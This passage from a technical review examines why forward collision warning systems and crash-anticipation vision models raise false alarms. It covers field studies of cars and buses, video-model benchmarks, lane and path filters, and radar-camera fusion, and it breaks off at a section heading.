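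The presence of a vehicle directly ahead is less informative. Among the Tesla warnings, there was a vehicle ahead in 17.4% of spurious alerts and about 64.5% of warnings at every other level of danger, so its presence helps to identify spurious alerts but does little to separate harmless situations from dangerous ones. In the Evoque and the Volvo, 17% of warnings with no vehicle ahead were spurious, and the odds of a spurious alert were about 82 times as high as with a vehicle ahead. That is partly true by definition, since an alert is only spurious if there is no relevant vehicle. All nine warnings of an imminent crash occurred with a vehicle ahead.

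False alarms also depend on the type of road. In the Teslas, 62.7% of spurious alerts came on residential streets and other smaller roads, and 12.9% on motorways and trunk roads. Motorways and trunk roads had the largest share of warnings of a possible crash, 44.2%, but there were so few of these warnings that the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 71%. These figures are shares of warnings, not rates per mile, so they partly reflect where the owners drove. The more serious motorway warnings came at an average speed of 35 mph, where the limit is typically 65 mph, which suggests many occurred in congested traffic.

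Making a system less sensitive at junctions could lose useful warnings, because junctions accounted for 27.5% of the Teslas' warnings about a crash that was possible but not imminent, and only 7.2% of their spurious alerts. Curves are a better place to reduce sensitivity. Seaman and colleagues found that 5.8% of warnings on curves were spurious, and that the odds of a spurious alert were about four times as high there as elsewhere. Rain and snow made no clear difference in their data, although the range of uncertainty was wide.

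In *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, Svenson, Grove and colleagues also looked at what the truck and the other vehicle were doing. When the driver had to act, the other vehicle had done something, such as braking or changing lanes, in 60% of impact alerts and 71% of AEB activations. When no action was needed, the truck was simply approaching or passing the other vehicle in more than 80% of cases.

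Filtering objects by location alone can remove only some false alarms. Discarding everything outside the car's lane should remove alerts about bridges, guardrails and cars in the next lane, provided the system knows where its lane is. It would not remove alerts about a slower vehicle in the same lane that the driver has seen and is about to overtake. For those, the system needs some sign of what the driver intends. Svenson and colleagues note that a driver who is overtaking is likely to be accelerating and may have the turn signal on.

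## Why do vision models predict crashes that do not happen?

A crash anticipation model has no written rule to check, so an engineer looking for the cause of a false alarm has to examine the training videos, their labels, how the model reaches a decision, and the tests researchers used to choose it.

### Labels that make ordinary driving count as dangerous

Early crash anticipation models learned from crude labels. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which labels every frame of a video dangerous if the video ends in a crash and safe if it does not. One standard collection, the Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD), consists of five-second clips, and according to *NSF-HRPT* (2026), every crash in it happens in the last half-second of the clip. A frame from four seconds before the crash therefore has the same label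 as the frame just before impact, even if the car that causes the crash is not yet in view.

Frames like that one also appear in the safe videos, with the opposite label. A model that cannot tell the two apart does best in training by giving both the same score, equal to the share labeled "dangerous". DAD has 620 crash clips and 1,130 normal ones, so the score for an ordinary street would settle at about 0.35 instead of 0. Researchers typically give the early frames less weight in training, which lowers the score but does not correct the label. The model still learns to score ordinary driving as somewhat risky, so a small change in the image can push the score past the warning threshold.

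Zhao, Zou and colleagues trained a model to predict when a crash will happen, because annotators can mark the moment of impact much more precisely than the beginning of danger. Their model takes half a second of video (five frames) and produces 20 scores, one for each tenth of a second over the next two seconds. If the crash comes 1.2 seconds after the last frame, the twelfth score should be 1 and the other 19 should be 0. If the crash is more than two seconds away, all 20 should be 0, so the early part of a crash video serves as an example of safe driving. The system warns if any score crosses a threshold.

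The model was tested on two sets of crash videos, CAP and DADA, using only crashes that involved the ego vehicle. Recall was averaged over three points in time before the crash, and only over thresholds that kept the false positive rate on safe segments at 10% or less. On CAP it was 43%, compared with 30% for the best earlier method, and on DADA it was 33%, compared with 24%.

The new labels are only part of the reason for this improvement. Zhao, Zou and colleagues also changed the part of the network that processes the video, so that it analyses the five frames together instead of analysing each one separately and then combining the results. A conventional model had an average recall of 28% on CAP. Adding only the new labels and their output layers lowered it to 25%. The new video network alone raised it to 37%, and the two together raised it to 43%. Predicting the time of a crash seems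 to help only if the model can measure motion well, which makes sense because one frame can show how close a car is but not how fast it is approaching.

Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, got almost the same result with simpler labels. They labelled the last two seconds before a crash as dangerous and everything earlier as safe, and used these labels to train a large video network pretrained on other footage. Its average recall on CAP was 42%. Their full method, PRE-ACT, adds a risk level that stays at 0 until two seconds before impact, then rises to about 0.56 at 1.5 seconds, 0.82 at one second and 1 at impact. The model also learns to rank segments by how close they are to the crash. With the same network, these additions raised average recall to 48%.

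The next table breaks the CAP results down by how long before the crash the video segment ended. (Each figure is an average over all the permitted thresholds, so recall at the limit itself is higher.)

| Segment ends | Best earlier method, up to 10% false positives | Zhao, Zou and colleagues, up to 10% | PRE-ACT, up to 10% | Zhao, Zou and colleagues, up to 1% | PRE-ACT, up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
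| 0.5 s before the crash | 41.8% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 33.7% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 s before | 29.7% | 39.8% | 46.5% | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| 1.5 s before | 19.9% | 21.4% | 20.1% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes in the last second or so before impact. At 1.5 seconds, the newer models are within about a percentage point of the best earlier one. The defensive drivers that Goldshmidt and colleagues tested would typically have acted 1.7 seconds before impact, so better labels have mainly improved warnings that come later than a careful driver would want.

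Labels based on the time of impact can also be wrong. If a motorcycle comes out from behind a lorry 0.7 seconds before a crash, the frames from 1.5 seconds before the crash show nothing unusual, but both methods still treat them as leading to one. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) adds a third option, "observe", between silence and an alert, for scenes where the evidence is not yet clear.

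### Busy scenes that look like danger

Even with correct labels, a model can learn a visual shortcut, which is a feature that appears alongside danger in the training videos but has nothing to do with it. For example, the Car Crash Dataset contains 1,500 crash clips, but *NSF-HRPT* notes that its 3,000 normal clips come from a separate collection. If the two collections were filmed with different cameras or in different countries, a model could score well by recognising the source. In DAD, crashes always come at the end of the clip, which could be another shortcut.

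Hicsonmez and colleagues found signs that their model had learned something specific to its training videos. Its average recall on a third set of dashcam videos, from Nexar, was 51% when its training included other Nexar videos and 36% when it trained only on CAP. They attribute the drop to differences in geography, cameras and traffic. The test can't show which features the model relied on.

General-purpose AI models learn from far more varied images, which might make them less prone to such shortcuts. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, on 740 videos of driving, daily life, healthcare and industrial work. An accident happens in 481 of the videos, and the other 259 are safe. Every 0.3 seconds, each model received up to three seconds of the latest footage and either issued a warning or did not.

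Models that caught more hazards also tended to give more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.64. With only 13 models, several of them from the same companies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so Zhao, Xie and colleagues go too far in describing the relationship as almost linear. A hazard counted as caught only if the first warning came after the danger became visible and at least a second before the accident, and named the right cause. No model managed this in more than 20% of the accident videos.

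Claude Opus 4.7 warned on 81.9% of the safe driving clips but only 22.7% of the safe daily-life clips. The table compares these false alarm rates with the share of real accidents that each model warned about at least a second ahead. Any such warning counted, regardless of the reason the model gave or how early it came.

| Model | Driving, accident clips | Driving, safe clips | Daily life, accident clips | Daily life, safe clips |
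|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 97.1% | 90.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.6% | 81.9% | 84.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 51.4% | 38.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 14.3% | 23.4% | 10.4% |

All four models warned about as often on safe driving clips as on those that ended in an accident. This comparison makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because the safe clips are longer (a median of 40 seconds, against 18 for the accident clips) and so gave more opportunities for a false alarm.

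Zhao, Xie and colleagues suggest that the models respond to how much is going on in a scene. Danger at home tends to look unusual from the start, as with open flames, a fall, or a person appearing at 2:30 in the morning. On the road, cars merge and pedestrians cross all the time, and the seconds before a collision look much the same. To tell normal traffic from an impending collision, a model has to work out where each car and pedestrian is heading.

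The reasons the models gave for their warnings fit this explanation. Of 504 warnings that came at the right time but gave the wrong reason, 37% named the wrong object of the right type and 34% named a different type of object. In one case, a brown car was pulling out of a parking space, but the model warned about a turquoise bus.

However, this remains a hypothesis, because nobody varied how busy the scenes were while keeping everything else the same. It also doesn't fully explain the difference between domains, since Gemini 3.1 Pro warned on 96.6% of ordinary surveillance clips, which count as daily life and come from fixed cameras.

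#### Newer models

Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, tested six newer models and measured false alarms on the same 259 safe videos. Claude Opus 5.5 warned on 16% of the five-second windows, GPT-6 Astra on 9% and Gemini 4 Argon on 7%. Three people who judged windows from 30 of the safe videos warned on 13%.

Next to 81.9%, these figures look like an enormous improvement, but much of the difference comes from the unit. Zhao, Xie and colleagues counted a whole clip as a false positive if the model warned even once, and an average safe driving clip of 36 seconds gave the model about 119 chances to do so. Opus 4.7 gave an average of 38.9 warnings per safe driving clip, so it warned at about a third of its chances. The same calculation over all 259 safe videos gives roughly 17% for Opus 4.7, 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5% for GPT-5.4. On this measure Gemini has improved a lot, Claude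 has hardly changed, and GPT may have become slightly worse. (The two studies used different window lengths and somewhat different instructions, so small differences mean little.)

Vasileva also tested more directly whether the warnings depend on the hazard. In 207 real crash videos, she used an AI video editor to erase the other road user involved in the crash and fill in the background. As a control, she used the same editor to change only that road user's colour. Half a second before impact, the models warned less often on the erased version than on the recoloured one, by 62 percentage points for Astra, 55 for Argon and 49 for Opus 5.5.

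The true effect is probably larger, because the editor sometimes failed. In 19 of 100 randomly sampled videos, it left the road user visible or added a replacement. On the 81 successful edits, the differences were 77, 69 and 62 points. These models clearly respond to the hazard itself, so a reaction to busy scenes can't explain most of their warnings just before a crash.

Irrelevant scene content could explain more of the models' earlier warnings. One second before the hazard appeared, as judged by annotators, Opus 5.5 warned on 57% of the crash clips, while people warned on 25%. Erasing the other road user at that point lowered the model's warning rate by only about 19 percentage points, so most of those early warnings probably had some other cause. Half a second before the original impact, Opus 5.5 still warned on 25 of the 81 clips from which the road user had been successfully erased.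 A person who watched the same edited clips without knowing the models' answers agreed with only three of those 25 warnings.

The model with the lowest rate on safe windows, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL at 4%, gave no warning before the accident in 52% of the hazard clips.

### Evidence that does not reach the decision

A model that raises a false alarm may still have had the information to recognise the scene as safe. Zhou (2026) investigated this in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, using still images of construction sites. Although it isn't a driving study, it separates causes that the driving studies can't.

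Zhou prepared two versions of each of 355 scenes with an excavator, pasting the same worker close to the machine in one and well clear of it in the other. Zhou then asked two small vision-language models whether the worker was in danger of being struck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hazard" for about three-quarters of the images in which the worker was far away, and InternVL3.5-8B did so for all of them. Distance made little difference, as Qwen still answered "hazard" 66% of the time in the quarter of images where the worker was farthest away.

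Next, Zhou trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' internal activity whether the worker was near or far. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Qwen's own answers scored 0.68, while the classifier scored 0.82 on scenes it had not been trained on. For InternVL, the scores were 0.63 and 0.91. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, similar classifiers showed that the model had correctly represented the worker, the excavator and the safe distance between them.

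The models' hazard scores depended more on whether a worker and an excavator appeared in the same picture than on whether the worker was in the danger zone. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker into the danger zone. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2.

If driving models fail in the same way, sharper images or a better detector wouldn't help much, because the information is already in the model. Removing irrelevant background would help only if it removed whatever triggers the false alarm. When Zhou erased the worker completely, Qwen's "hazard" answers fell from 76% to 11%, but InternVL's stayed at 100%, apparently because an excavator and a question about danger were enough to produce that answer.

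A filter that removes pedestrians from dashcam video would have to remove only those who are not in danger, since removing all of them would be unacceptable. This requires the same judgement that the model gets wrong. A filter that could make this judgement reliably might work better after the model, where it could cancel false warnings, than before it.

Zhou tried something similar, adjusting Qwen's internal state only when the near-or-far classifier indicated that the worker was far away. This cleared 58% of the safe images while catching 78% of the real hazards. Changing the warning threshold to catch the same share of hazards would have cleared only 36% of the safe images, so the correction passes the test required of a relevance filter. But it had no effect on InternVL's answers, and the classifier did little better than chance on unedited photographs of real sites.

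It isn't clear how far this applies to cars. Both models are small and date from 2025, and the newer models that Vasileva tested respond strongly to the hazard itself. Danger in the construction images depends on distance, while on the road it depends mainly on motion.

### Tests that reward early alarms

Researchers choose models by their test scores, so a test that rewards false alarms will favour models that give them. Lead time is especially easy to inflate. *Predict and Resist* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as the time between the first confident prediction of a crash and the crash itself.

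Suppose a model warns about a parked van six seconds before a crash. The van doesn't move, but five seconds later a motorcycle pulls out and the car hits it. The usual method records a lead time of six seconds, although the warning had nothing to do with the motorcycle. More false alarms make it more likely that one will come early in the video, which increases the average lead time. A model that warned constantly would get the highest possible score, at least 4.5 seconds on DAD's five-second clips.

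Zhao, Zou and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes after the danger first appeared, as judged by annotators. They treat any earlier alarm as false and give a missed crash a lead time of zero. Danger appeared an average of 1.86 seconds before the crash in CAP and 1.66 seconds in DADA, so no model's average lead time can exceed those figures. Some earlier papers reported lead times of more than three seconds, which Zhao, Zou and colleagues attribute to false alarms.

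The corrected lead times are short. With false positives limited to 10%, their model averages 0.86 seconds on CAP, and PRE-ACT averages 1.13 seconds. With a 1% limit, the averages fall to 0.44 and 0.82 seconds.

The correction assumes that nobody could have foreseen the crash before the annotated moment, which isn't always true. Vasileva showed 120 of the DADA crash clips to three people, and a majority warned before that moment in 29% of the clips. Some of these warnings were probably ordinary false alarms, since a majority also warned early in 10% of the safe clips, but the difference suggests that attentive people often notice danger before the annotated moment. Zhao, Zou and colleagues also present four examples of the annotations, of which they consider two too early and one too late. The corrected method would therefore penalise a model that correctly predicted a crash before the annotated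 moment.

Hicsonmez and colleagues criticise the standard tests for another reason. These tests compare segments from the last two seconds before the crash with segments from shortly before the danger appears, so a model can give high risk scores earlier in the drive without losing marks. Their alternative, the separation score, covers the whole video up to the crash:

separation score = (1 − average risk before the danger appears + average risk after it appears) ÷ 2

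On CAP, PRE-ACT gave an average risk of 0.344 before the danger appeared and 0.792 afterwards, for a separation score of 0.724, where a perfect model would score 1. The simpler version, with only yes-or-no labels, gave 0.420 and 0.808, for a score of 0.694. It was slightly better at recognising danger that had already appeared, but its separation score was lower because it also gave ordinary driving higher risk scores.

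A model that always gave the same risk would get a separation score of 0.5, so 0.724 is a little less than halfway from useless to perfect. The score also averages risk instead of counting alarms. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1 throughout 20 seconds of safe driving, except for one second at 0.9. With a warning threshold of 0.5, the driver would hear a false alarm, but the average risk would rise only from 0.10 to 0.14, and the score would fall by only 0.02. The score is a useful check on how a model treats ordinary driving, but it can't replace a count of false alarms.

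### From flagged segments to alerts per minute

Zhao, Zou and colleagues say that more than one false alarm a minute would be unacceptable in real use. Their main results allow a false positive rate of up to 10%, which sounds reasonably strict until one looks at the unit. They describe the safe examples in their tests at different times before a crash as half-second segments. A minute contains 120 of these, so a 10% rate means 12 flagged segments a minute. (Elsewhere they describe the safe examples as whole stretches of video before the danger appears. A rate per stretch would convert differently.)

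A system can merge neighbouring flagged segments into a single alert, so 12 flagged segments may produce fewer than 12 alerts. If the 12 came in runs of four, the driver would hear three alerts a minute, each lasting two seconds. The system would stay within the limit of one alert a minute only if all 12 fell in a single six-second run.

If the flagged segments were all isolated, the false positive rate would have to be below 1 in 120, or 0.83%, to stay within the limit. A 1% limit on the false positive rate is therefore closer to what Zhao, Zou and colleagues consider acceptable. Under that limit, average recall on CAP one second before the crash falls from 40% to 9% for their model and from 47% to 11% for PRE-ACT.

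Even one false alarm a minute is far more than the Tesla owners' rate of one every 21 miles, and further still above the J2400 guideline's limit of less than one a week. An hour of driving a day adds up to 50,400 half-second segments a week. One isolated false alarm among these would give a false positive rate of about 0.002%, roughly 1/5,000 of the 10% in the main results.

The usual collections of crash videos are too small to measure a false alarm rate as low as 0.002%. At that rate, a model would give one false alarm in about seven hours of safe driving, so a reliable estimate would need many times that much footage. CAP's 800 test videos probably total about an hour and a half, including the crashes.

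## How do rules about lanes, paths and object types screen out irrelevant objects?

A hand-written relevance filter is a list of conditions that an object must meet before the system warns the driver about it. Engineers can read and check such a list, which they can't do with a learned model. But each condition depends on an assumption about the road, and when a real threat breaks that assumption, the driver may get a late warning or none.

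*Vehicle Collision Warning Based on Combination of the YOLO Algorithm* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical camera-only system. The software detects vehicles and estimates each one's time to collision (TTC) in the usual way. It warns if a vehicle's TTC is under 3 seconds and the vehicle overlaps a triangle on the image. The triangle's tip is at the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road seem to meet. A vehicle counts as overlapping if any part of the bottom edge of its bounding box lies between the triangle's two sides.

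In one test scene, a car in the next lane was 2.8 metres away and the gap was closing at 2.7 metres per second. Its TTC was about one second, but the system gave no warning because the car was outside the triangle. A filter most needs to remove nuisance alerts of this kind, since most false alarms in the Tesla study occurred with a vehicle in an adjacent lane. Miao and colleagues present example scenes instead of error rates, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the triangle removes.

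### The conditions in order

A fuller filter might apply these conditions in turn:

1. The object overlaps a fixed region of the image, such as the triangle.
2. It is in the same lane as the ego vehicle, according to the lane markings.
3. It is in the corridor that the ego vehicle is about to drive through, which the software predicts from speed and steering.
4. It belongs to a relevant class, such as vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists.
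5. The software has tracked it for some minimum time.
6. Its TTC is below the warning threshold.

The first three rules are different ways to test whether an object is in the car's way, and many systems use only one of them. They can also fail together. One design that Chitraranjan and colleagues review uses the lane markings when the camera can find them and otherwise assumes the car will go straight.

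The class condition removes signs, bridges and shadows, as long as the detector doesn't misclassify them as vehicles. It also removes real obstacles that the detector has not been trained to recognise, such as a fallen load.

The minimum tracking time removes detections that last only a frame or two. Waiting for ten frames at 30 frames per second takes a third of a second, during which a car at 72 km/h travels almost 7 metres. Miao and colleagues calculate speed from the change in distance over one second, to smooth out jitter in the boxes, so their system can't properly assess a vehicle until it has been in view for a second.

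The filter checks TTC last because TTC means little for an object that is not in the way, as the overtaking example shows. An object has to pass every condition, so the misses add up. If four conditions each wrongly and independently rejected 2% of real threats, the filter would miss nearly 8% of them.

### What happens on a bend

On flat ground, the triangle corresponds to a straight strip of road ahead of the car. On a bend, the car's path curves away from that strip. For moderate distances, the sideways gap between the two is roughly:

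sideways gap = distance² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend)

On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the middle of a straight strip projected ahead of the car is about 6 metres (2,500 ÷ 400) from the car's actual path at a distance of 50 metres. A lane is typically about 3.5 metres wide, so the strip is off by nearly two lanes.

This causes false alarms on the outside of the bend. If cars are parked beside the lane there, those between roughly 10 and 45 metres ahead fall at least partly inside a strip one lane wide. At 72 km/h, the ego vehicle has a TTC below 3 seconds for all of them.

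The same error can delay a warning about a real threat. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 72 km/h and a car 1.8 metres wide has stopped in its lane, further round the bend. The TTC reaches 3 seconds when the stopped car is 60 metres away, but the car doesn't touch the strip until it is about 33 metres away, when the TTC is 1.6 seconds. A driver who takes one second to react then has 13 metres left and would have to brake at about 15 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is more than ordinary tyres can do. With 3 seconds' warning, 5 metres per second squared would have been enough.

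Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their region becomes inaccurate when the car turns, but say that this causes false alarms and "almost never causes missed alarms". That is hard to reconcile with the geometry, unless late warnings are not counted as missed alarms. Another design in Chitraranjan and colleagues' review assumes that the road never bends more tightly than a 250-metre radius. On a curve that tight, the car's path would be 5 metres off a straight line at 50 metres, where the warning region ends. To keep the error there within half a lane, the radius would have to be at least about 700 metres.

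### Curved corridors

The obvious remedy is to curve the corridor, as Nedevschi, Vatavu and Oniga do in *Forward Collision Detection based on Elevation Map from Dense Stereo*. Their "drivable tunnel" follows the arc on which the car is currently moving. The software calculates this arc from the car's speed, steering angle and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning). It also extracts the outlines of obstacles from a 3D map provided by two cameras, and warns if an outline crosses into the tunnel at an unsafe distance.

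The tunnel's length depends on speed and a chosen warning time, which Nedevschi and colleagues set to 3 seconds in their tests, so it also acts as the TTC threshold. In one example, the car ahead was moving at almost the same speed as the ego vehicle, so the tunnel ended before reaching it and the system gave no warning. The researchers tested the system in city traffic at distances of up to 50 metres but did not count false alarms.

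Yaw rate describes the bend the car is on now. It is close to zero on the straight just before a bend, so the tunnel points straight ahead until the driver starts to turn. During a lane change, the tunnel curves to the side even though the road is straight.

General Motors tried to solve this by combining several sources in a large trial with the US road-safety agency. NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test* (2005) describes the system, which used radar to detect objects and four methods to predict the road ahead:

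| Source | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw rate | Straight roads and steady curves | Entering or leaving a bend, S-bends, lane changes |
| Satellite positioning and a digital map | Bends further ahead | Wrong position, or missing or inaccurate map data |
| Paths of other vehicles, from radar | Long distances in traffic | Empty roads |
| Lane markings, from a camera | Lane changes and the road nearby | Bends further ahead |

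Combining them reduced false alarms during lane changes and gentle changes of direction. Poles, trees and guardrails at the start and end of curves still commonly caused errors. Seaman and colleagues later also found that spurious alerts were more common on curves. Camera-based lane detection has improved since 2005, but a camera still can't detect lane markings hidden by a hill or a lorry in front.

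### Motion that spreads from a point

Another kind of filter uses optical flow, the movement of points in the image. When an object approaches the camera in a straight line, all its points move away from a single point in the image, called the focus of expansion. The position of that point shows whether the object is on a collision course.

The rear of a braking car directly ahead expands from a point within its own outline, so it grows without moving much across the image. A slower car in the next lane also grows as the ego vehicle overtakes it, but it expands from a point off to one side, so it slides towards the edge of the image. An overhead sign slides upwards in the same way.

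*On-Road Collision Warning Based on Multiple FOE Segmentation Using a Dashboard Camera* (2014) describes a system that analyses only objects in a high-risk area called the danger zone. The system first runs a series of checks to remove false detections as early as possible, then groups the remaining points by their focus of expansion to separate different objects. For objects in the danger zone, it checks that it can track them steadily and estimates their time to collision (TTC).

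Like the method based on an object's width, this one works without knowing the distance to the object. If a point is 40 pixels from the focus of expansion and moving away from it at 20 pixels per second, the TTC is 40 ÷ 20 = 2 seconds. The software also doesn't have to recognise the object, so in principle it could warn about the fallen load that a class filter would discard.

Bends are a problem here too, because the camera turns with the car. At 72 km/h on the 200-metre bend, it turns at 0.1 radians per second. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that moves everything near the middle of the picture sideways at about 100 pixels per second, five times the motion in the example. If the software doesn't subtract this rotation accurately, it will put the focus of expansion in the wrong place.

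### Filtering out bus stops

The clearest before-and-after figures are for Mobileye Shield+, a commercial product that warns bus drivers about pedestrians and cyclists. Englander, Cacic and colleagues studied its unneeded warnings in *Collision Avoidance System for Buses*. They work for Mobileye and Rosco Collision Avoidance, so their evaluation was not independent.

A bus approaching a stop turns towards the kerb, at up to about 45 degrees, and briefly heads straight at the people waiting there before it straightens. The system correctly calculates a short TTC and warns the driver, who was about to straighten up anyway. Englander and colleagues call this a "subjective sensitivity" alert, which is a nuisance alert as this report uses the term.

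In a Washington State pilot, 20 buses drove about 438,000 miles and produced 8,817 collision warnings. Englander and colleagues classed 1,847 of these (21%) as subjective sensitivity alerts, nearly all from the front camera. They sorted 1,314 of the front-camera alerts by location and found that 1,022 occurred at bus stops and 158 at pedestrian crossings.

They then programmed the system to recognise the manoeuvre by the turn towards the kerb, the turn back and the sharp slowing, and to be less sensitive to pedestrians during it. In most cases, a yellow light replaced the flashing red light and sound. The table shows collision warnings per 1,000 miles at two transit operators before and after the change.

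| Camera | Operator A, before | Operator A, after | Operator B, before | Operator B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 51.8 | 27.1 | 111.4 | 48.2 |
| Left rear | 12.0 | 2.3 | 37.8 | 22.0 |
| Right rear | 3.4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 3.3 |

Front warnings fell by 48% and 57%. Englander and colleagues also report that the unneeded alerts themselves fell by as much as 90%.

These large reductions may not all be improvements. In the pilot, the researchers classed only 24% of front-camera warnings as unneeded. If the share was the same at these two operators, removing every unneeded warning would have cut the total by 24%, so the filter must also have removed many appropriate ones. The two operators may instead have had a higher share of unneeded warnings before filtering, since their warning rates were several times the pilot's. Something else might also have changed, because warnings from the left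 rear camera, on the side away from the kerb, fell by 81% at operator A.

Englander and colleagues did not measure how many real threats the filtered system missed, or compare it with the old system at a stricter threshold. Misses matter particularly here because bus stops are dangerous. According to US figures the paper cites, people waiting for or leaving a bus accounted for 22.3% of injuries and 10.8% of deaths in bus crashes between 2008 and 2015. The yellow light is a sensible compromise, but a driver looking elsewhere is less likely to notice it than a sound.

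### Stationary objects

The best-known drawback of relevance filtering is that it can make a system ignore stopped vehicles. Radar measures closing speed well, but older units gave little information about an object's height or outline. A bridge, a road sign and a stopped car directly ahead all approach at the ego vehicle's speed, so the software could easily confuse them. One solution was to ignore anything the radar had never detected moving.

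The General Motors trial tested this rule. Ordinary drivers in Michigan used the cars as their own for several weeks. The first 15 complained about unneeded alerts, about half of which came from stationary objects beside the road. The engineers then gave another 15 drivers a version that never warned about objects the radar had not seen moving. The last 66 drivers got a third version, which restored those warnings but added other features to reduce unneeded alerts.

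Even with the extra features, 36% of the third version's urgent alerts in manual driving were about stationary objects that were never in the car's path. Of 240 alerts about stationary objects, only one involved a vehicle that was in the car's path and close enough to justify a warning.

Ignoring those objects would therefore have removed 239 false alarms and one true warning. If a missed crash is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, keeping the alerts is worthwhile only if the driver in that one case had at least a 24% chance of crashing without the warning. But a single case is very weak evidence. The true share of justified alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.3%, and at 2.3%, a 4% chance of a crash would be enough to justify keeping them.

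Under this rule, the system can still warn about a car ahead that brakes to a halt, because the radar has already detected it moving. The danger is that the rule may screen out vehicles that had stopped before they came into view, such as a broken-down car or the end of a queue.

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driving assistance switched on hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the Tesla was following another vehicle, which changed lanes to avoid the truck 3 to 4 seconds before the crash. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated from 21 to 31 mph. The collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, when the truck was less than 7 metres away, and the automatic emergency braking (AEB) never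 activated. Nobody was injured.

The NTSB report attributes the difficulty to the short time a stationary vehicle is in view after the vehicle ahead moves away. It doesn't establish that the software had discarded earlier radar returns from the truck. The car's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle that comes into view this way. The driver was also inattentive, and the NTSB investigators concluded that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by watching the road.

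Tesla proposed a more selective alternative in 2016. *Upgrading Autopilot* explains that an overhead sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips, can appear on radar as an obstacle until it is too late to brake. Tesla's cars would record the positions of such objects and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. Fortune (2016) reported that this would produce a "whitelist" of harmless signs and bridges, and that the system would not act on radar-based decisions until the data showed that false braking would be rare. A list of places is safer than ignoring all stationary objects, but the software could still miss a car broken down under a listed bridge if it couldn't tell the car from the bridge.

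### Combining camera and radar

Adding a camera can reduce the need for such rules, because a camera can often distinguish a bridge from a car. Delphi, which supplied the radar for the General Motors trial, concluded that using a camera to classify what the radar detected could eliminate nearly all the remaining false alarms caused by roadside and overhead objects and by the radar's imprecise measurements of position. The trial did not test this prediction, because its cars used their forward camera only to find the lane.

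How much fusion helps depends on how the designer combines the two sensors. Suppose each sensor catches 95% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, and their errors are independent. If the system acts only when both sensors detect a threat, false alarms fall to 0.01% of safe situations, but the system catches only about 90% of real threats. If it acts when either sensor detects a threat, it catches 99.75% of real threats, but false alarms rise to about 2% of safe situations. In practice, the sensors share some errors, for instance when a lorry blocks both, so neither rule works quite as well as this.

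The Tesla in Culver City needed both sensors to agree before it would brake automatically. Tesla told investigators that the system can be slow to classify a vehicle with a complex or unusual shape as a threat, or can fail to do so. A fire truck parked diagonally across a lane may present such a shape, although no camera data survived to confirm it.

Sensor fusion mainly prevents spurious alerts. The London buses had both sensors, yet many of their AEB activations were still classed as false because the object, though real, was too far away to justify braking.

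### Vehicles and people who enter the path

A filter based on position also needs a rule for when an object outside the lane becomes relevant. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of the next lane and starts moving across at one metre per second. With 3.5-metre lanes, its nearer side crosses the line after about 0.85 seconds and its midpoint after 1.75 seconds. One design that Chitraranjan and colleagues review uses the midpoint of the car's bounding box, so it would react 0.9 seconds later than a rule that counts any overlap. But the overlap rule also reacts to cars that merely drift over the line.

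The General Motors system adjusted its zone based on the other vehicle's distance and sideways speed. But at short range, part of a vehicle in the next lane was often outside the radar's 15-degree field of view. As a vehicle left the lane, the radar could stop detecting its far side and miscalculate its centre, so the vehicle seemed to be cutting in.

Vehicles that shared the car's lane for only part of the approach caused 32% of urgent alerts in manual driving, most often because the vehicle ahead was turning off. A lane filter can't prevent these alerts, because the vehicle is still in the lane when the system has to decide whether to warn.

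Irrelevant pedestrians are even harder to screen out, because a system that warns 3 seconds ahead has to consider people who are still on the pavement. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in that time. Warning about all of them would be intolerable in a city, so Shield+ ignores pedestrians who are moving away from the bus or parallel to it and warns about those on a collision course. This works for someone already walking towards the road, but a person standing at the kerb shows no direction of travel until they step out.

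Track tests suggest that cars with driving assistance handle crossing traffic less well than traffic in their lane. In AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022), testers drove three such cars towards cyclists. The cars hit the cyclist in none of 15 runs when the cyclist was riding ahead in the same lane, but in 5 of 15 when the cyclist was crossing. The results don't show whether a relevance filter, late detection or slow braking caused the collisions.

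## Can a learned model be made to attend only to threats to its own car?

Researchers have tried giving each object in view a weight, removing objects from the scene to see which ones matter, and leaving out training videos of crashes that didn't involve the car with the camera. Models trained this last way have the best published scores, but most of those scores come from the company that sells the models. No experiment has separated the effect of choosing the videos from the effects of the other changes.

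### Weighting the objects in view

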